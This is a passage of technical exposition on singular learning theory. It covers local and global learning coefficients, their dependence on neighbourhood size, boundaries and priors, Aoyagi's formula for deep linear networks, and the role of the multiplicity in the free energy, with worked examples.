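A lemma of Lin's shows that the threshold reaches a final value as the neighbourhood shrinks. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) states that every point has a compact neighbourhood such that all smaller compact neighbourhoods of the point give the same threshold and multiplicity. The shape does not matter, so a small cube or cylinder around w* works as well as a ball.

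Lin's proof uses the resolution map g, which puts K in monomial form. The points that g sends to w* form the fibre over w*. Since g is proper, the fibre is compact, so finitely many charts centred on its points cover it.

The images of these charts together contain a neighbourhood of w*. If they did not, there would be parameters arbitrarily close to w* that come only from points outside the charts. Those points would accumulate somewhere outside the charts, and by continuity g would send the accumulation point to w*. The accumulation point would then lie in the fibre, which is impossible because the charts cover the whole fibre.

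Within this neighbourhood, the zeta function is a sum of integrals, one for each chart. The largest pole of each integral depends only on the exponents k_j and h_j at the chart's centre. Shrinking the neighbourhood of w* removes the outer part of each chart but keeps its centre, so the largest pole does not change.

The lemma gives no formula for the size of the neighbourhood. In the three-parameter network, a ball around a point of the line at height b must have a radius below |b|, and so no single radius works for the whole line. The limit can be very small even in a simple model. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, describes a worker who explains a poor career by her ability a and her circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. For a constant s between 0 and 1,

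K = ½a²[(c − s)² + (a − c)²].

The optimal parameters are the line a = 0, where she has no ability, and the isolated point a = c = s, where unfavourable circumstances exactly cancel her ability. The coefficient is 1 at the isolated point, where K is quadratic in both parameters, and 1/2 on the line. The point is a distance s from the line, so if s is 0.01, a ball of radius 0.02 around the point includes part of the line and has exponent 1/2.

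The radius of the ball does not affect the exponent when K is homogeneous around w*, meaning that multiplying the displacement w − w* by a number t multiplies K by a fixed power of t. Rescaling a large ball to a small one then changes the volume and the tolerance only by constant factors. The network's K is homogeneous of degree 4 around the origin, so every ball centred there has exponent 1/2. For K = w1²w2⁴, every ball centred at the origin has exponent 1/4.

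### The conditions of Lau and colleagues

In their volume definition, Lau and colleagues require only that no parameter in the ball have a lower loss than w*. In the network, balls of every radius around a1 = a2 = 0, b = 1 meet this requirement, so the definition, taken literally, gives that parameter more than one coefficient. The requirement does not keep the ball small, and Lau and colleagues recover the global coefficient by taking a global minimum as w* and the whole parameter space as the ball. Later papers, including *Patterning* (2026) and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), repeat this definition.

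Their free-energy formula also requires, for every P in the ball with L(P) = L(w*), that

λ(w*) ≤ λ(P),

so that w* is at least as degenerate as any nearby minimiser. Here λ(P) is the value at the point P, which comes from the charts over P and involves no ball. In the network, the condition excludes every radius of 1 or more, since the origin then lies in the ball and has coefficient 1/2.

Jin summarises the definition as one that assumes "no nearby minimizer is more degenerate". This can sound as if some minima had no local coefficient, but a small enough ball satisfies the condition at every local minimum. To see why, take a ball B small enough for Lin's lemma, so that its exponent is λ(w*). Suppose that some P inside B had the same loss as w* and a smaller coefficient. A tiny ball around P would fit inside B, and the volume of its near-optimal parameters would shrink roughly as ε^λ(P),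 more slowly than ε^λ(w*). That volume is part of V(ε) for B, so the exponent of B would be at most λ(P), which contradicts the choice of B. (If P lies on the surface of B, a slightly smaller ball excludes it.)

The condition therefore restricts the radius, not the choice of w*. It also explains why the coefficient can jump up, but not down, from w* to a sufficiently close minimiser. Such a minimiser can be less degenerate than w*, as the points of the line near the origin are, but it cannot be more degenerate.

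Muta and Imaizumi build the restriction into the definition by computing the threshold of a closed ball of radius δ around a local minimiser and then letting δ go to zero. They prove that the limit always exists. By Lin's lemma, the threshold already equals this limit at some positive δ, so taking the limit only avoids having to specify a small enough radius.

Their main theorem can sometimes show that a ball is too large. At any local minimum of an analytic loss, the number of non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian is at most 2λ(w*). In suitable coordinates the loss is a sum of squares, one for each such eigenvalue, plus a function of the remaining coordinates that can only add to the coefficient. At a1 = a2 = 0, b = 1 the Hessian has two non-zero eigenvalues, so λ(w*) is at least 1 and a ball with exponent 1/2 must be too large. The check can miss an oversized ball at a flatter minimum. For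 K = w⁴(w − 1)⁸ the coefficient at w = 0 is 1/4, and a ball that reaches w = 1 has exponent 1/8, but the second derivative at w = 0 is zero, so the check rules out neither value.

### Parameters on a boundary

So far w* has been an interior point of the parameter space W. But many statistical models restrict their parameters by inequalities, so w* can also lie on the boundary of W. For example, a mixture of two distributions reduces to one of them when the mixing weight is 0, which is an endpoint of its range. Lin stresses the boundary case because the parameter space of one model is often part of the boundary of a more complex one, and model selection has to compare the two models.

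Let K = (w1 + w2)². On the whole plane, the parameters with K ≤ ε form a strip around the line w1 + w2 = 0. The width of the strip is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2 at the origin. If the model allows only w1 ≥ 0 and w2 ≥ 0, the origin is the only optimal parameter. The parameters with K ≤ ε then form the triangle w1 + w2 ≤ √ε in that quadrant, which has area ε/2, so λ = 1.

A boundary cannot lower the coefficient, because it only removes volume. It may leave the coefficient unchanged. With the single restriction w1 ≥ 0, for example, half of the strip remains and λ is still 1/2.

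The direction of the cut matters as well as its size. Lin computes the threshold of the function xy² on two wedges with their corner at the origin. The threshold is 2/3 on the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y and 1/2 on its mirror image, 0 ≤ y ≤ x, which has the same area. The function is smallest near the axis y = 0, where it vanishes quadratically, and only the second wedge runs along that axis.

At a boundary point, one therefore intersects the small neighbourhood with W before computing the volume. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) defines the local coefficient this way. The stabilization result still holds, and Lin's proof covers this case by resolving the functions in the inequalities together with K. Once the neighbourhood is small enough, its size no longer affects the value, though the shape of W at w* still does. Muta and Imaizumi avoid the issue by taking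 W to be an open set, which contains none of its boundary points.

### Priors that vanish

A smooth prior that is positive at w* does not change the local coefficient or the global one. Aoyagi notes that such a prior does not change the multiplicity either.

If the prior is zero at w*, the coefficient can rise. For K = w² and a prior proportional to |w| on the interval from −1 to 1, the prior weight of the near-optimal parameters is

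V(ε) = ∫ |w| dw over |w| ≤ √ε, which equals ε.

The coefficient is 1 instead of 1/2 because the prior gives little weight to near-optimal parameters, although there are as many of them as before. Lin's general rule is that if K vanishes like w_j^(2k) in a coordinate w_j and the prior vanishes like |w_j|^τ, then that coordinate's candidate for λ changes from 1/(2k) to (τ + 1)/(2k). The exponent τ has the same role as the Jacobian's exponent h in a resolution.

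The effect of a zero in the prior depends on whether the prior vanishes along the optimal set or only at w*. With two parameters, K = w1² and a prior proportional to |w2|, the prior is zero at the origin but positive at most other optimal parameters nearby, so the coefficient at the origin remains 1/2. In the three-parameter network, a prior proportional to |b| vanishes on the plane b = 0 and raises the coefficient there from 1/2 to 1. With this prior, a ball around a1 = a2 = 0, b = 1 has exponent 1 at every radius, although a logarithmic factor appears once the ball crosses the plane.

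Lin's results cover priors that are the absolute value of an analytic function times a smooth positive function. If a prior is only smooth, V(ε) may not have a finite exponent. For example, the function exp(−1/w²), extended by zero at w = 0, is smooth but approaches zero faster than any power of w. With this prior and K = w², V(ε) decreases faster than any power of ε.

### The order of the limits

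The definition contains two limits. One first fixes the radius r and lets the tolerance ε go to zero, which gives the exponent of that ball, and only then lets r go to zero:

λ(w*) = lim (r → 0) lim (ε → 0) log V_r(ε) / log ε,

where V_r(ε) is the weight of the near-optimal parameters in the ball of radius r.

The reverse order, fixing ε and shrinking the ball, gives a useless answer. Since the loss is continuous, every parameter in a small enough ball has a loss within ε of L(w*), so V_r(ε) is the weight of the entire ball. Under the normalised prior φ̄ that weight is 1, so its logarithm and the ratio are both 0. With plain volume, the weight is proportional to r^d and the ratio grows without bound as r goes to zero. Neither result depends on the model, the data or the choice of w*.

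Shrinking the radius r and the loss threshold ε together can produce almost any apparent exponent between 0 and the true coefficient. At a1 = a2 = 0, b = 1 in the network, the near-optimal volume for a small radius is about 4πrε, and the ball's volume is (4/3)πr³, so the normalised weight is about 3ε/r². If r shrinks as ε^α, with α between 0 and 1/2, the weight scales as ε^(1 − 2α). The apparent exponent is then 1 − 2α, although the true coefficient is 1 and no ball comes near the plane. At α = 1/4 the apparent exponent is 1/2, which happens to equal the coefficient on the plane.

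The same order of limits applies to the free energy, with 1/n in place of ε, so the ball stays fixed while the number of samples n grows. If the radius instead shrinks as 1/√n, the free energy under φ̄ has no log n term, and the complexity penalty disappears. This is because K(w) − K(w*) rises at most quadratically with distance near a minimum, so n times this difference stays bounded throughout the ball, and the data never separate the better parameters in the ball from the worse ones. For λ(w*) to appear, the ball must remain much wider than the set of parameters that n samples cannot distinguish from w*, but exclude more degenerate minimisers. Practical estimators replace the ball with a Gaussian term that pulls towards w*, and its strength has to meet both requirements at a finite n.

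## How does the coefficient differ between minima, and how do the local values give the global one?

The global learning coefficient is the smallest local coefficient among parameters in the optimal set W0. All parameters in W0 have the same loss, but their local coefficients can differ, so a network can have optimal parameters whose local coefficient is well above the global one.

### Why the smallest local value is the global one

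Lin proves this for parameter spaces that are compact (closed and bounded) and have analytic boundaries. The argument is short when stated in terms of volumes. Let K be the population loss minus its minimum, so K is zero exactly on W0. Around each optimal parameter P, choose an open ball small enough to have the exponent λ(P). W0 is a closed subset of a compact set, so it is compact, and finitely many of these balls cover it. Call them B1, …, Bk and their centres P1, …, Pk.

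The parameters outside all the balls form a compact set on which K is positive, so K has a smallest value δ > 0 there. Once ε is below δ, every near-optimal parameter lies in at least one ball. If V_i(ε) is the volume of near-optimal parameters in B_i, then

max V_i(ε) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V_1(ε) + … + V_k(ε).

Apart from logarithmic factors, V_i(ε) is close to c_i ε^λ(P_i). As ε goes to zero, the terms with the smallest exponent shrink most slowly and become the largest, so both sides of the inequality scale with that exponent, and so does V(ε). A large constant on another term only means that ε must be smaller before this happens. For example, if one ball contributes √ε and another contributes 1,000ε, the two are equal at ε = 10⁻⁶, and √ε is larger below that.

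So far λ is the minimum over the k centres. For any other optimal parameter Q, the near-optimal volume in a small ball around Q is part of V(ε), so its exponent λ(Q) cannot be below λ. Therefore λ is the minimum over all of W0, and at least one parameter attains it.

Lin's own proof uses the zeta function. It splits the integral over W into finitely many integrals over small neighbourhoods, using smooth weights that add up to one. The leading pole of the sum is the leading pole of one of these integrals. An integral over a neighbourhood where K stays above zero has no poles, so only the parameters in W0 matter.

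The parameter space has to be bounded. In the three-parameter network, K = ½b²(a1² + a2²), suppose that a1 and a2 range over the whole plane. At distance ρ from the origin of that plane, b can move by √(2ε)/ρ in either direction from zero before K exceeds ε. The circumference of a circle of radius ρ is proportional to ρ, which cancels the 1/ρ, so rings of equal width contribute equal volume. The total volume is therefore infinite for every ε and has no exponent.

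The local coefficient takes only finitely many values on W0, even when W0 is a continuum. Because W0 is compact, finitely many charts of a resolution cover it, and each chart has only finitely many candidate values (h_j + 1)/(2k_j).

### The values in the three-parameter network

In this network, the coefficient is 1/2 at every point of the plane b = 0, including the origin, and 1 at every other point of the line a1 = a2 = 0. The global coefficient is the smaller value, 1/2.

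Lau and colleagues interpret the coefficient as a number of bits. Halving the tolerance shrinks the near-optimal volume by a factor of 2^λ, so singling out the near-optimal set takes λ more bits. Each halving adds half a bit near a point on the plane and a full bit near a point on the line.

Parameters near the line contribute little to the total volume. With (a1, a2) in the unit disc and b between −1 and 1, the total was 4π√(2ε) − 4πε. The part with |b| above 1/2 contains only parameters close to the line and has volume 4πε for ε up to 1/8. That is 0.7% of the total at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.07% at ε = 10⁻⁶.

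The same comparison holds for the Bayesian posterior. All the parameters in W0 give the same distribution here, so they have the same empirical loss, and the term nL_n cancels when we compare two neighbourhoods. The ratio of their posterior weights then grows as n to the power of the difference between their coefficients, apart from a bounded random factor and possible logarithmic factors. The odds in favour of a small ball on the plane over one on the line therefore grow as √n.

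Local coefficients can differ much more in a larger model. If we train 100 separate copies of the network together, each with its own inputs and output, K is a sum of 100 functions of separate parameters, and the coefficients add by Lin's rule for sums. Each copy contributes 1/2 or 1, depending on where its parameters lie. The global coefficient is 50, but a solution with every copy on its line has coefficient 100.

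### Smooth parts of the optimal set

At most optimal parameters W0 is a smooth surface. Let its dimension near P be d − c. The number c is its codimension, the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. If K rises quadratically in all of these directions, then suitable coordinates turn it into

K = u1² + … + uc²,

and the other d − c coordinates drop out. As in a regular model with c parameters, λ(P) = c/2. The plane in the three-parameter network has codimension 1 and the line has codimension 2, which gives 1/2 and 1.

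K can also rise more slowly than quadratically in some directions, but this only adds near-optimal volume, so λ(P) is at most c/2 at any smooth point. By Muta and Imaizumi's theorem, λ(P) is also at least half the number of non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. The two bounds are equal, and so determine λ(P), whenever that number equals the codimension c.

When it does not, the coefficient can lie strictly between the bounds. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, gives as an example a mixture model for the number of heads in two tosses of a coin. In the model, the coin is one of two kinds. One shows heads with probability ½ + θ1 and has weight ½ − τ in the mixture, while the other shows heads with probability ½ + θ2 and has weight ½ + τ. The coin is actually fair.

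If θ1 = θ2 = 0, both kinds of coin are fair and their weights make no difference. W0 therefore contains a line along which only τ varies. This line has codimension 2, so the coefficient on it is at most 1.

To first order, the distribution of the count depends only on the average bias,

m = (½ − τ)θ1 + (½ + τ)θ2,

and K is quadratic in m. If m stays at zero while θ1 and θ2 move in opposite directions, the distribution changes only in proportion to θ2², so K grows as θ2⁴. In the coordinates m, θ2 and τ, K behaves like m² + θ2⁴ up to constant factors. The square contributes 1/2 and the fourth power 1/4, so λ = 3/4.

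Kurumadani reaches the same value with two successive blow-ups. They are centred on the whole line, because W0 continues along it in both directions and blowing up the origin alone would not work. The calculation treats τ as a constant.

This mixture has other optimal parameters at the ends of the range of τ. At τ = ½, the first kind of coin has weight zero, so θ1 is free as long as θ2 = 0. If θ1 is not zero, K is quadratic in both the average bias and the weight of the first kind of coin, and λ = 1. The two lines of optimal parameters have the same dimension and belong to the same three-parameter model, but their coefficients are 3/4 and 1.

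### Points where pieces meet

The coefficient at an optimal parameter is never higher than at nearby optimal parameters. So at a point where several pieces of W0 cross, the coefficient is at most the smallest of the typical values on those pieces. At the origin of the three-parameter network, it equals that smallest value.

It can also be lower. For example,

K = w1² w2² (w1 − w2)²

is zero on three lines through the origin. Away from the origin, K is quadratic across each line, so λ = 1/2. At the origin, the blow-up w2 = w1v turns K into w1⁶v²(1 − v)² with Jacobian |w1|. The coordinate w1 gives the candidate (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3, and the coefficient at the crossing is 1/3. This single point determines the global coefficient, although it has no area and not even any length. With only two crossing lines, as in K = w1²w2², the origin has the same exponent as the lines and differs only in its multiplicity.

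The local coefficient at a smooth point is therefore at least as large as the global one. Kurumadani uses this to get upper bounds on global coefficients, by giving a formula for the local value at many smooth points, where the calculation is easier.

### An isolated point can be more degenerate than a line

It is natural to think of degeneracy as the number of directions in which one can move without raising the loss. The 2023 preprint by Lau, Murfet and Wei has an example that contradicts this:

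K = (w1 − 1)² (w1² + w2²)⁴.

This loss is zero on the line w1 = 1 and at the origin. Changing w2 along the line keeps the loss at zero, while any small movement away from the origin raises it. Judged by the number of free directions, the line is more degenerate than the origin.

Near the line, K is approximately (w1 − 1)² (1 + w2²)⁴, which is quadratic in w1 − 1, so λ = 1/2. Near the origin, (w1 − 1)² is close to 1, so K is approximately (w1² + w2²)⁴ = r⁸, where r is the distance from the origin. A blow-up gave λ = 1/4 for this function, and the parameters with K ≤ ε form a disc of area about πε^(1/4). The origin, an isolated minimum, therefore has the smaller coefficient and determines the global one.

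At height w2, the near-optimal strip around the line has width 2√ε/(1 + w2²)². Integrating this width over the infinite line gives an area of π√ε. The disc's area has the same constant, π, so the disc is ε^(−1/4) times as large as the strip. At a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁴, it is about ten times as large.

With a uniform prior on a large square and no sampling noise, the posterior from 1,000 samples would put about six times as much weight around the origin as around the line. A learner that followed the posterior would therefore be more likely to end up near the origin, even though no direction is free there, because the loss rises so slowly in every direction.

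The degree of the first non-zero terms in the power series of K at a point, called the order, measures this slowness. It is 8 at the origin and 2 on the line. If the order at P is k and the model has d parameters, then

1/k ≤ λ(P) ≤ d/k.

The upper bound holds because K is at most a constant times r^k, so every point in a ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/k) is near-optimal. For the lower bound, K rises like r^k in some direction, so the near-optimal part of each line in that direction has length at most a constant times ε^(1/k).

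Lin conjectured a relation between order and coefficient that would make the search for the global value easier. One of its consequences would be that the minimum always occurs at a point of highest order. That is true of the example above and of the three-parameter network, but it is not true in general. Consider

K = (w1 − 1)² (w1² + w2² + w3²)².

The origin has order 4, and K is close to r⁴ there, so the near-optimal volume is proportional to ε^(3/4) and λ = 3/4. On the plane w1 = 1 the order is only 2, yet λ is smaller, at 1/2. This is possible because the coefficient is at the upper end of the range its order allows at the origin, and at the lower end on the plane. Finding the smallest coefficient therefore requires comparing the coefficients, not just the orders.

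### Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks

For most neural networks, nobody knows the exact coefficient at any parameter. Deep linear networks are the main exception. Such a network has no activation functions and multiplies its input by M matrices in turn, so it computes a single linear map, W_M ⋯ W_1. Its optimal set is still complicated, because many different choices of matrices have the same product.

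Let the layers have widths H_0, …, H_M, where H_0 is the number of inputs and H_M the number of outputs. Let r be the rank of the true linear map and let Δ_j = H_j − r be the spare width of layer j. Aoyagi's formula uses a set Σ of ℓ + 1 of the narrowest layers. If S is the sum of Δ_j over Σ, the set has to satisfy three conditions:

- every layer outside Σ is wider than every layer in Σ;
- S is at least ℓ times the largest Δ_j in Σ;
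- S is less than ℓ times the smallest Δ_j outside Σ.

If Σ contains every layer, only the condition on the largest Δ_j in Σ remains. Let a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The global coefficient is then

λ = ½[r(H_0 + H_M) − r²] + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + ½ Σ Δ_iΔ_j,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different layers in Σ.

The set of matrices of rank r has dimension r(H_0 + H_M) − r², so a regular model of such matrices would have a learning coefficient of half that. The remaining terms come from layer width in excess of r.

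The three-parameter network has widths 2, 1 and 1, and its true map is zero, so r = 0 and the spare widths are also 2, 1 and 1. Σ cannot contain only the two layers of width 1, because S would then be 2 and the smallest spare width outside Σ is also 2. Σ therefore contains all three layers, so ℓ = 2, S = 4 and a = 2. The formula gives 0 + 0 − 16/8 + ½(2 + 2 + 1) = 1/2, as before. If the true output is x1 instead, then r = 1, the spare widths are 1, 0 and 0, and λ = ½(3 − 1) = 1, which also agrees with the earlier calculation.

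Depth makes a large difference. The following table lists the formula's values for networks in which every layer has width 100 and the true map is zero.

| Number of matrices | Parameters | Half the parameters | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,750 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2,750 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2,525 |

A single matrix is a regular model. Each additional matrix adds 10,000 parameters, but λ falls and then levels off at 2,525. Lau and colleagues evaluated the formula for many random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths between 100 and 2,000, and also found that λ falls with depth.

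### Local values in linear networks

Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, which is the smallest local one. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator against this formula, but they measured the local coefficient at randomly chosen optimal parameters. They did not expect the local values to differ much between optimal parameters, but said they could not be certain.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the formula provides only a lower bound in such a test. They give the exact value at any optimal parameter when all layers have the same width d. (Their restatement of Aoyagi's theorem has "largest" instead of "smallest" in the last condition on Σ. For widths 3, 3, 4 and 10 and a zero true map, that version would allow both 4.5 and 4. The correct value is 4.)

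The local formula builds on a classification by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers does not change the network's output. It is a smooth and invertible change of parameters, so it does not change the local coefficient either. The ranks of all products of consecutive weight matrices determine the parameter up to changes of basis of this kind, including changes at the input and output. Hitchcock and Hoogland call this list of ranks the rank pattern.

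The coefficient at a given parameter depends on the rank patterns that are at least as large as the parameter's own in every entry and still have a product of rank r. The maximal patterns among them correspond to the large pieces of W0 that pass through the parameter. A sum over the entries of each pattern gives the codimension of its piece, and the local coefficient is half the smallest codimension.

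For example, if W1 and W2 are 2 × 2 matrices and the true map is zero, the minima are the pairs with W2W1 = 0. If W1 is invertible, W2 must be zero, and changing any of its four entries raises the loss. The codimension is therefore 4, and λ = 2. The same holds if W2 is invertible and W1 is zero. If both matrices have rank 1, the column space of W1 must be the null space of W2. These pairs form a five-dimensional set in the eight-dimensional parameter space, so the codimension is 3 and λ = 3/2.

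The remaining cases, in which one matrix is zero and the other has rank at most 1, lie on the edge of this five-dimensional piece and also have λ = 3/2. Aoyagi's formula gives a global value of 3/2, so a trained network with one invertible matrix and one zero matrix would have a local coefficient a third higher than the global value.

The coefficient can vary in this way only if the true map has rank less than d. If the map has full rank d, every matrix in the chain must be invertible, so W0 is smooth and λ = d²/2 at every optimal parameter.

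Finding the maximal rank patterns requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, so Hitchcock and Hoogland computed general local values only for networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. At the most degenerate parameters, the local value equals the global one, which Aoyagi's formula gives. They could therefore test sampling methods at those parameters on networks of about 100 million parameters.

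Results from linear networks may not generalise to other models. In linear networks the coefficient is always half the codimension of W0 at the parameter, while in other models half the codimension is only an upper bound. Linear networks therefore have no counterpart to the coin mixture, with coefficient 3/4, or the isolated point with coefficient 1/4, since half the codimension is 1 in both cases. Testing an estimator only on linear networks doesn't show whether it works for this kind of degeneracy.

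### How the values change with the truth

All the values above depend on the true distribution, and they can jump when it changes slightly. In the three-parameter network, the coefficient is 1/2 when the true output is zero, which is the simpler case, and 1 when the true output is c·x1 for any non-zero c, however small.

The jump can also go the other way. Take the regression model

y = (w1² + w2² + w3²)x + noise,

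where x has mean zero and variance one, and let the true slope be t. Then K = ½(w1² + w2² + w3² − t)². If t = 0, the origin is the only optimal parameter, K is ½r⁴, and λ = 3/4. If t is positive, the optimal parameters form a sphere of radius √t, K is quadratic across it, and λ = 1/2. An arbitrarily small increase in the true slope therefore lowers the coefficient.

If t is negative, no parameter fits the truth, and the origin is again the best one. The excess loss is |t|r² + ½r⁴, which is quadratic in all three parameters near the origin, so λ = 3/2. The same model therefore has a coefficient of 3/2 when the true slope is negative, 3/4 when it is zero, and 1/2 when it is positive.

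The rule for nearby optimal parameters therefore applies only when K is fixed. When the true distribution changes, the coefficient can fall even if the old and new optimal parameters are close together.

### Other model classes

With two parameters, one can in principle compute the coefficient at every point. If K is a polynomial, W0 consists of isolated points and curves. Except at finitely many points, K vanishes to a fixed even order 2k along each curve, which gives λ = 1/(2k). The algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues finds the exact value at the exceptional points. It applies to their polynomial networks because the repeated weights leave only two parameters.

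With more parameters, upper bounds are easier to find than exact values. For models with finitely many possible outcomes, Lin gives an upper bound on the coefficient at a point using the Newton polyhedron, the higher-dimensional version of the Newton polygon. Lin builds the polyhedron from the equations that set the model's probabilities equal to the true ones. These equations are often polynomial even where K is not. The bound is exact if the equations reduce to monomials, and also under a weaker condition that Lin's software can check.

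Kurumadani (2026) also gives upper bounds on the global coefficient for non-linear networks with one hidden layer. A trained network's local coefficient can be higher than the bound, because the network may not be at one of the most degenerate points of W0.

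## What does the multiplicity add?

The multiplicity m is a positive integer that can differ between minima with the same coefficient λ. When m is above 1, the volume law contains a logarithmic factor. The three-parameter network has m = 1 at every optimal parameter. Removing one of its two inputs changes the loss to K = ½a²b², which has m = 2 at the origin.

### Three definitions

The multiplicity m has three equivalent definitions. It is the order of the zeta function's largest pole. It is also the largest number of coordinates in a single resolution chart that tie for the minimum of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). In the volume law, m − 1 is the exponent of the log(1/ε) factor that multiplies ε^λ.

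Each tied coordinate contributes a factor proportional to 1/(z + λ) to its chart's integral, so the order of the pole equals the number of tied coordinates. Adding the integrals for different charts does not raise the order.

A short probability argument connects the tied coordinates to the volume. Draw each u_j between 0 and 1 with density proportional to u_j^(h_j), as the Jacobian requires. The number −log(u_j^(2k_j)) then has an exponential distribution with rate (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). In the chart, log(1/K) is the sum of these numbers, and K is at most ε when the sum is at least log(1/ε). The coordinates with the smallest rate are the most likely to produce a large sum. If m of them share the rate λ, their sum s has the density

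λ^m s^(m−1) e^(−λs) / (m − 1)!.

At s = log(1/ε), the exponential equals ε^λ and the power of s equals (log 1/ε)^(m−1). The other coordinates have larger rates and change only the constant. The logarithm appears because the tied coordinates can produce a large sum in many ways. One of them can be extremely small, or several can be moderately small.

### Two crossing lines

Let K = w1²w2² on the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. The condition K ≤ ε means that |w1w2| is at most √ε. In the positive quarter of the square, any w2 qualifies if w1 is below √ε, which gives an area of √ε. For larger w1, the allowed range of w2 is √ε/w1, and integrating it from √ε to 1 gives ½√ε log(1/ε). The four quarters together have the area

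V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The zeta function is 4/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at −1/2.

The logarithm comes from the neighbourhood of the origin. Around a point (a, 0) with a > 0, take a square that extends a distance r < a in each direction. For small ε, the near-optimal region inside it has area 2√ε log((a + r)/(a − r)), which is a constant times √ε. The coefficient is therefore 1/2 everywhere on the axes, while m is 2 at the origin and 1 at every other point on them.

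As ε shrinks, the near-optimal area concentrates near the origin, but very slowly. The square from −0.1 to 0.1 covers 1% of the full square. It contains 42% of the near-optimal area at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 69% at ε = 10⁻¹², and it reaches 90% only at about ε = 10⁻³⁹.

More lines through a point don't necessarily raise m. With three lines, as in w1²w2²(w1 − w2)², the coefficient at the origin falls to 1/3, and m is 1 because only one coordinate of the blow-up attains this value. *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds* (Kosta and Windisch, 2024) derives formulas for λ and m for products of this kind in any number of dimensions and provides code that computes both.

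The Newton polygon also gives m when K is a monomial. Drton and colleagues restate the general rule that m is the codimension of the face where the diagonal enters the polygon. For w1²w2², the diagonal enters at the corner, which has codimension 2, so m = 2. For w1²w2⁴, it enters along an edge, so m = 1.

### Comparing pairs

We compare two minima with the same loss by ordering their pairs (λ, m). The pair with the smaller λ comes first, and if the λs are equal, the pair with the larger m comes first. Lin chose this order to match the free energy, in which the earlier pair has the smaller penalty once n is large enough. The global pair is the first of all the local pairs, so the global m is the largest local m among the optimal parameters with the smallest λ.

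*Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) states that if several points attain the minimum, m is the largest of their counts, so the counts are not added. For example, K = w²(w − 1)² has two zeros, each with λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Each contributes about 2√ε to the volume, for a total of about 4√ε with no logarithm. In the zeta function, the two leading terms are both multiples of 1/(z + ½), so their sum is too. A higher-order pole requires a product of such factors, which occurs only when the tied coordinates belong to the same chart.

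The multiplicity also restricts the size of the ball. Lau and colleagues require that no minimiser in the ball have a smaller coefficient than w*. For K = w1²w2², a ball of radius 0.6 around (0.5, 0) meets this condition, because λ is 1/2 at every minimiser. But the ball contains the origin, so the volume of its low-loss region has a logarithmic factor, and the multiplicity m is 2 for the ball but 1 at its centre. Comparing the pairs (λ, m) instead of λ alone rules out this ball.

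### The log log n term

Up to a constant, the complexity penalty in the free energy is minus the logarithm of the near-optimal volume at ε = 1/n, which is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

A larger multiplicity therefore lowers the free energy, because there are more near-optimal parameters than ε^λ alone would suggest.

For K = w1²w2² one can check the size of the remaining terms. With a uniform prior on the square and no sampling noise, the density of K is ¼ t^(−1/2) log(1/t), and its Laplace transform is

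Z(n) ≈ (√π/4) n^(−1/2) (log n + 1.96).

The number 1.96 comes from the derivative of the gamma function at 1/2.

With m = 2 and n = 10⁶, log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.63, so the extra term lowers (F_n − nL_n(w*))/log n by 0.19. In the example, the coefficient is 0.5, so the first two terms of the free energy give 0.31. Z(n) gives 0.36 instead, because the constants still matter at this sample size.

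Practical estimators use a different quantity. They temper the posterior by multiplying the log-likelihood by an inverse temperature β, which replaces n by nβ in the penalty. The slope of the penalty against log β is then

λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ).

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) is the average of nL_n(w) over the posterior at β = 1/log n. The estimator of Lau and colleagues is a local version that subtracts nL_n(w*) from this average and divides by log n to get the slope. At n = 10⁶, a multiplicity of m = 2 lowers the slope by 0.09, about half as much as it lowers the free-energy ratio.

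| n | Reduction in (F_n − nL_n(w*))/log n for m = 2 | Reduction in the slope at β = 1/log n for m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 10⁶ | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 10⁹ | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 10¹² | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Both reductions go to zero, but the first falls below 0.05 only at about n = 10³⁹. Kurumadani gives a similar correction for the expected excess loss of Bayesian prediction, which to this order is λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n). For λ = 1/2, m = 2 and n = 10⁶, this is 14% below λ/n.

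*On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Imai, 2019) examines why WBIC tends to overestimate the log marginal likelihood in experiments. Imai lists three quantities needed to prove this bias: the multiplicity, the bounded term of WBIC, and the bounded term of the log marginal likelihood. By itself, a multiplicity m above 1 counteracts the overestimation, because it raises the log marginal likelihood by (m − 1) log log n and WBIC has no such term.

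### Sums, products and large multiplicities

Lin's rules for products and sums of functions of separate parameters also give the multiplicity m. A product has the multiplicity of the factor with the smaller coefficient, or the sum of the multiplicities if the coefficients tie. A sum has multiplicity m1 + m2 − 1, because the integral in the free energy factors into two integrals, whose powers of log n, m1 − 1 and m2 − 1, add.

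A regular model has m = 1 by the sum rule, since K is a sum of squares in suitable coordinates. For 100 separate copies of the one-input network, K = ½(a1²b1² + … + a100²b100²). Each copy has λ = 1/2 and m = 2 at its origin, so the whole model has λ = 50 and m = 101. At n = 10⁶, λ log n is 691 and (m − 1) log log n is 263. The second term is the same fraction of the first as in a single copy, so a large model does not by itself make it negligible.

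Deep linear networks can have still larger multiplicities. Aoyagi gives the formula

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1,

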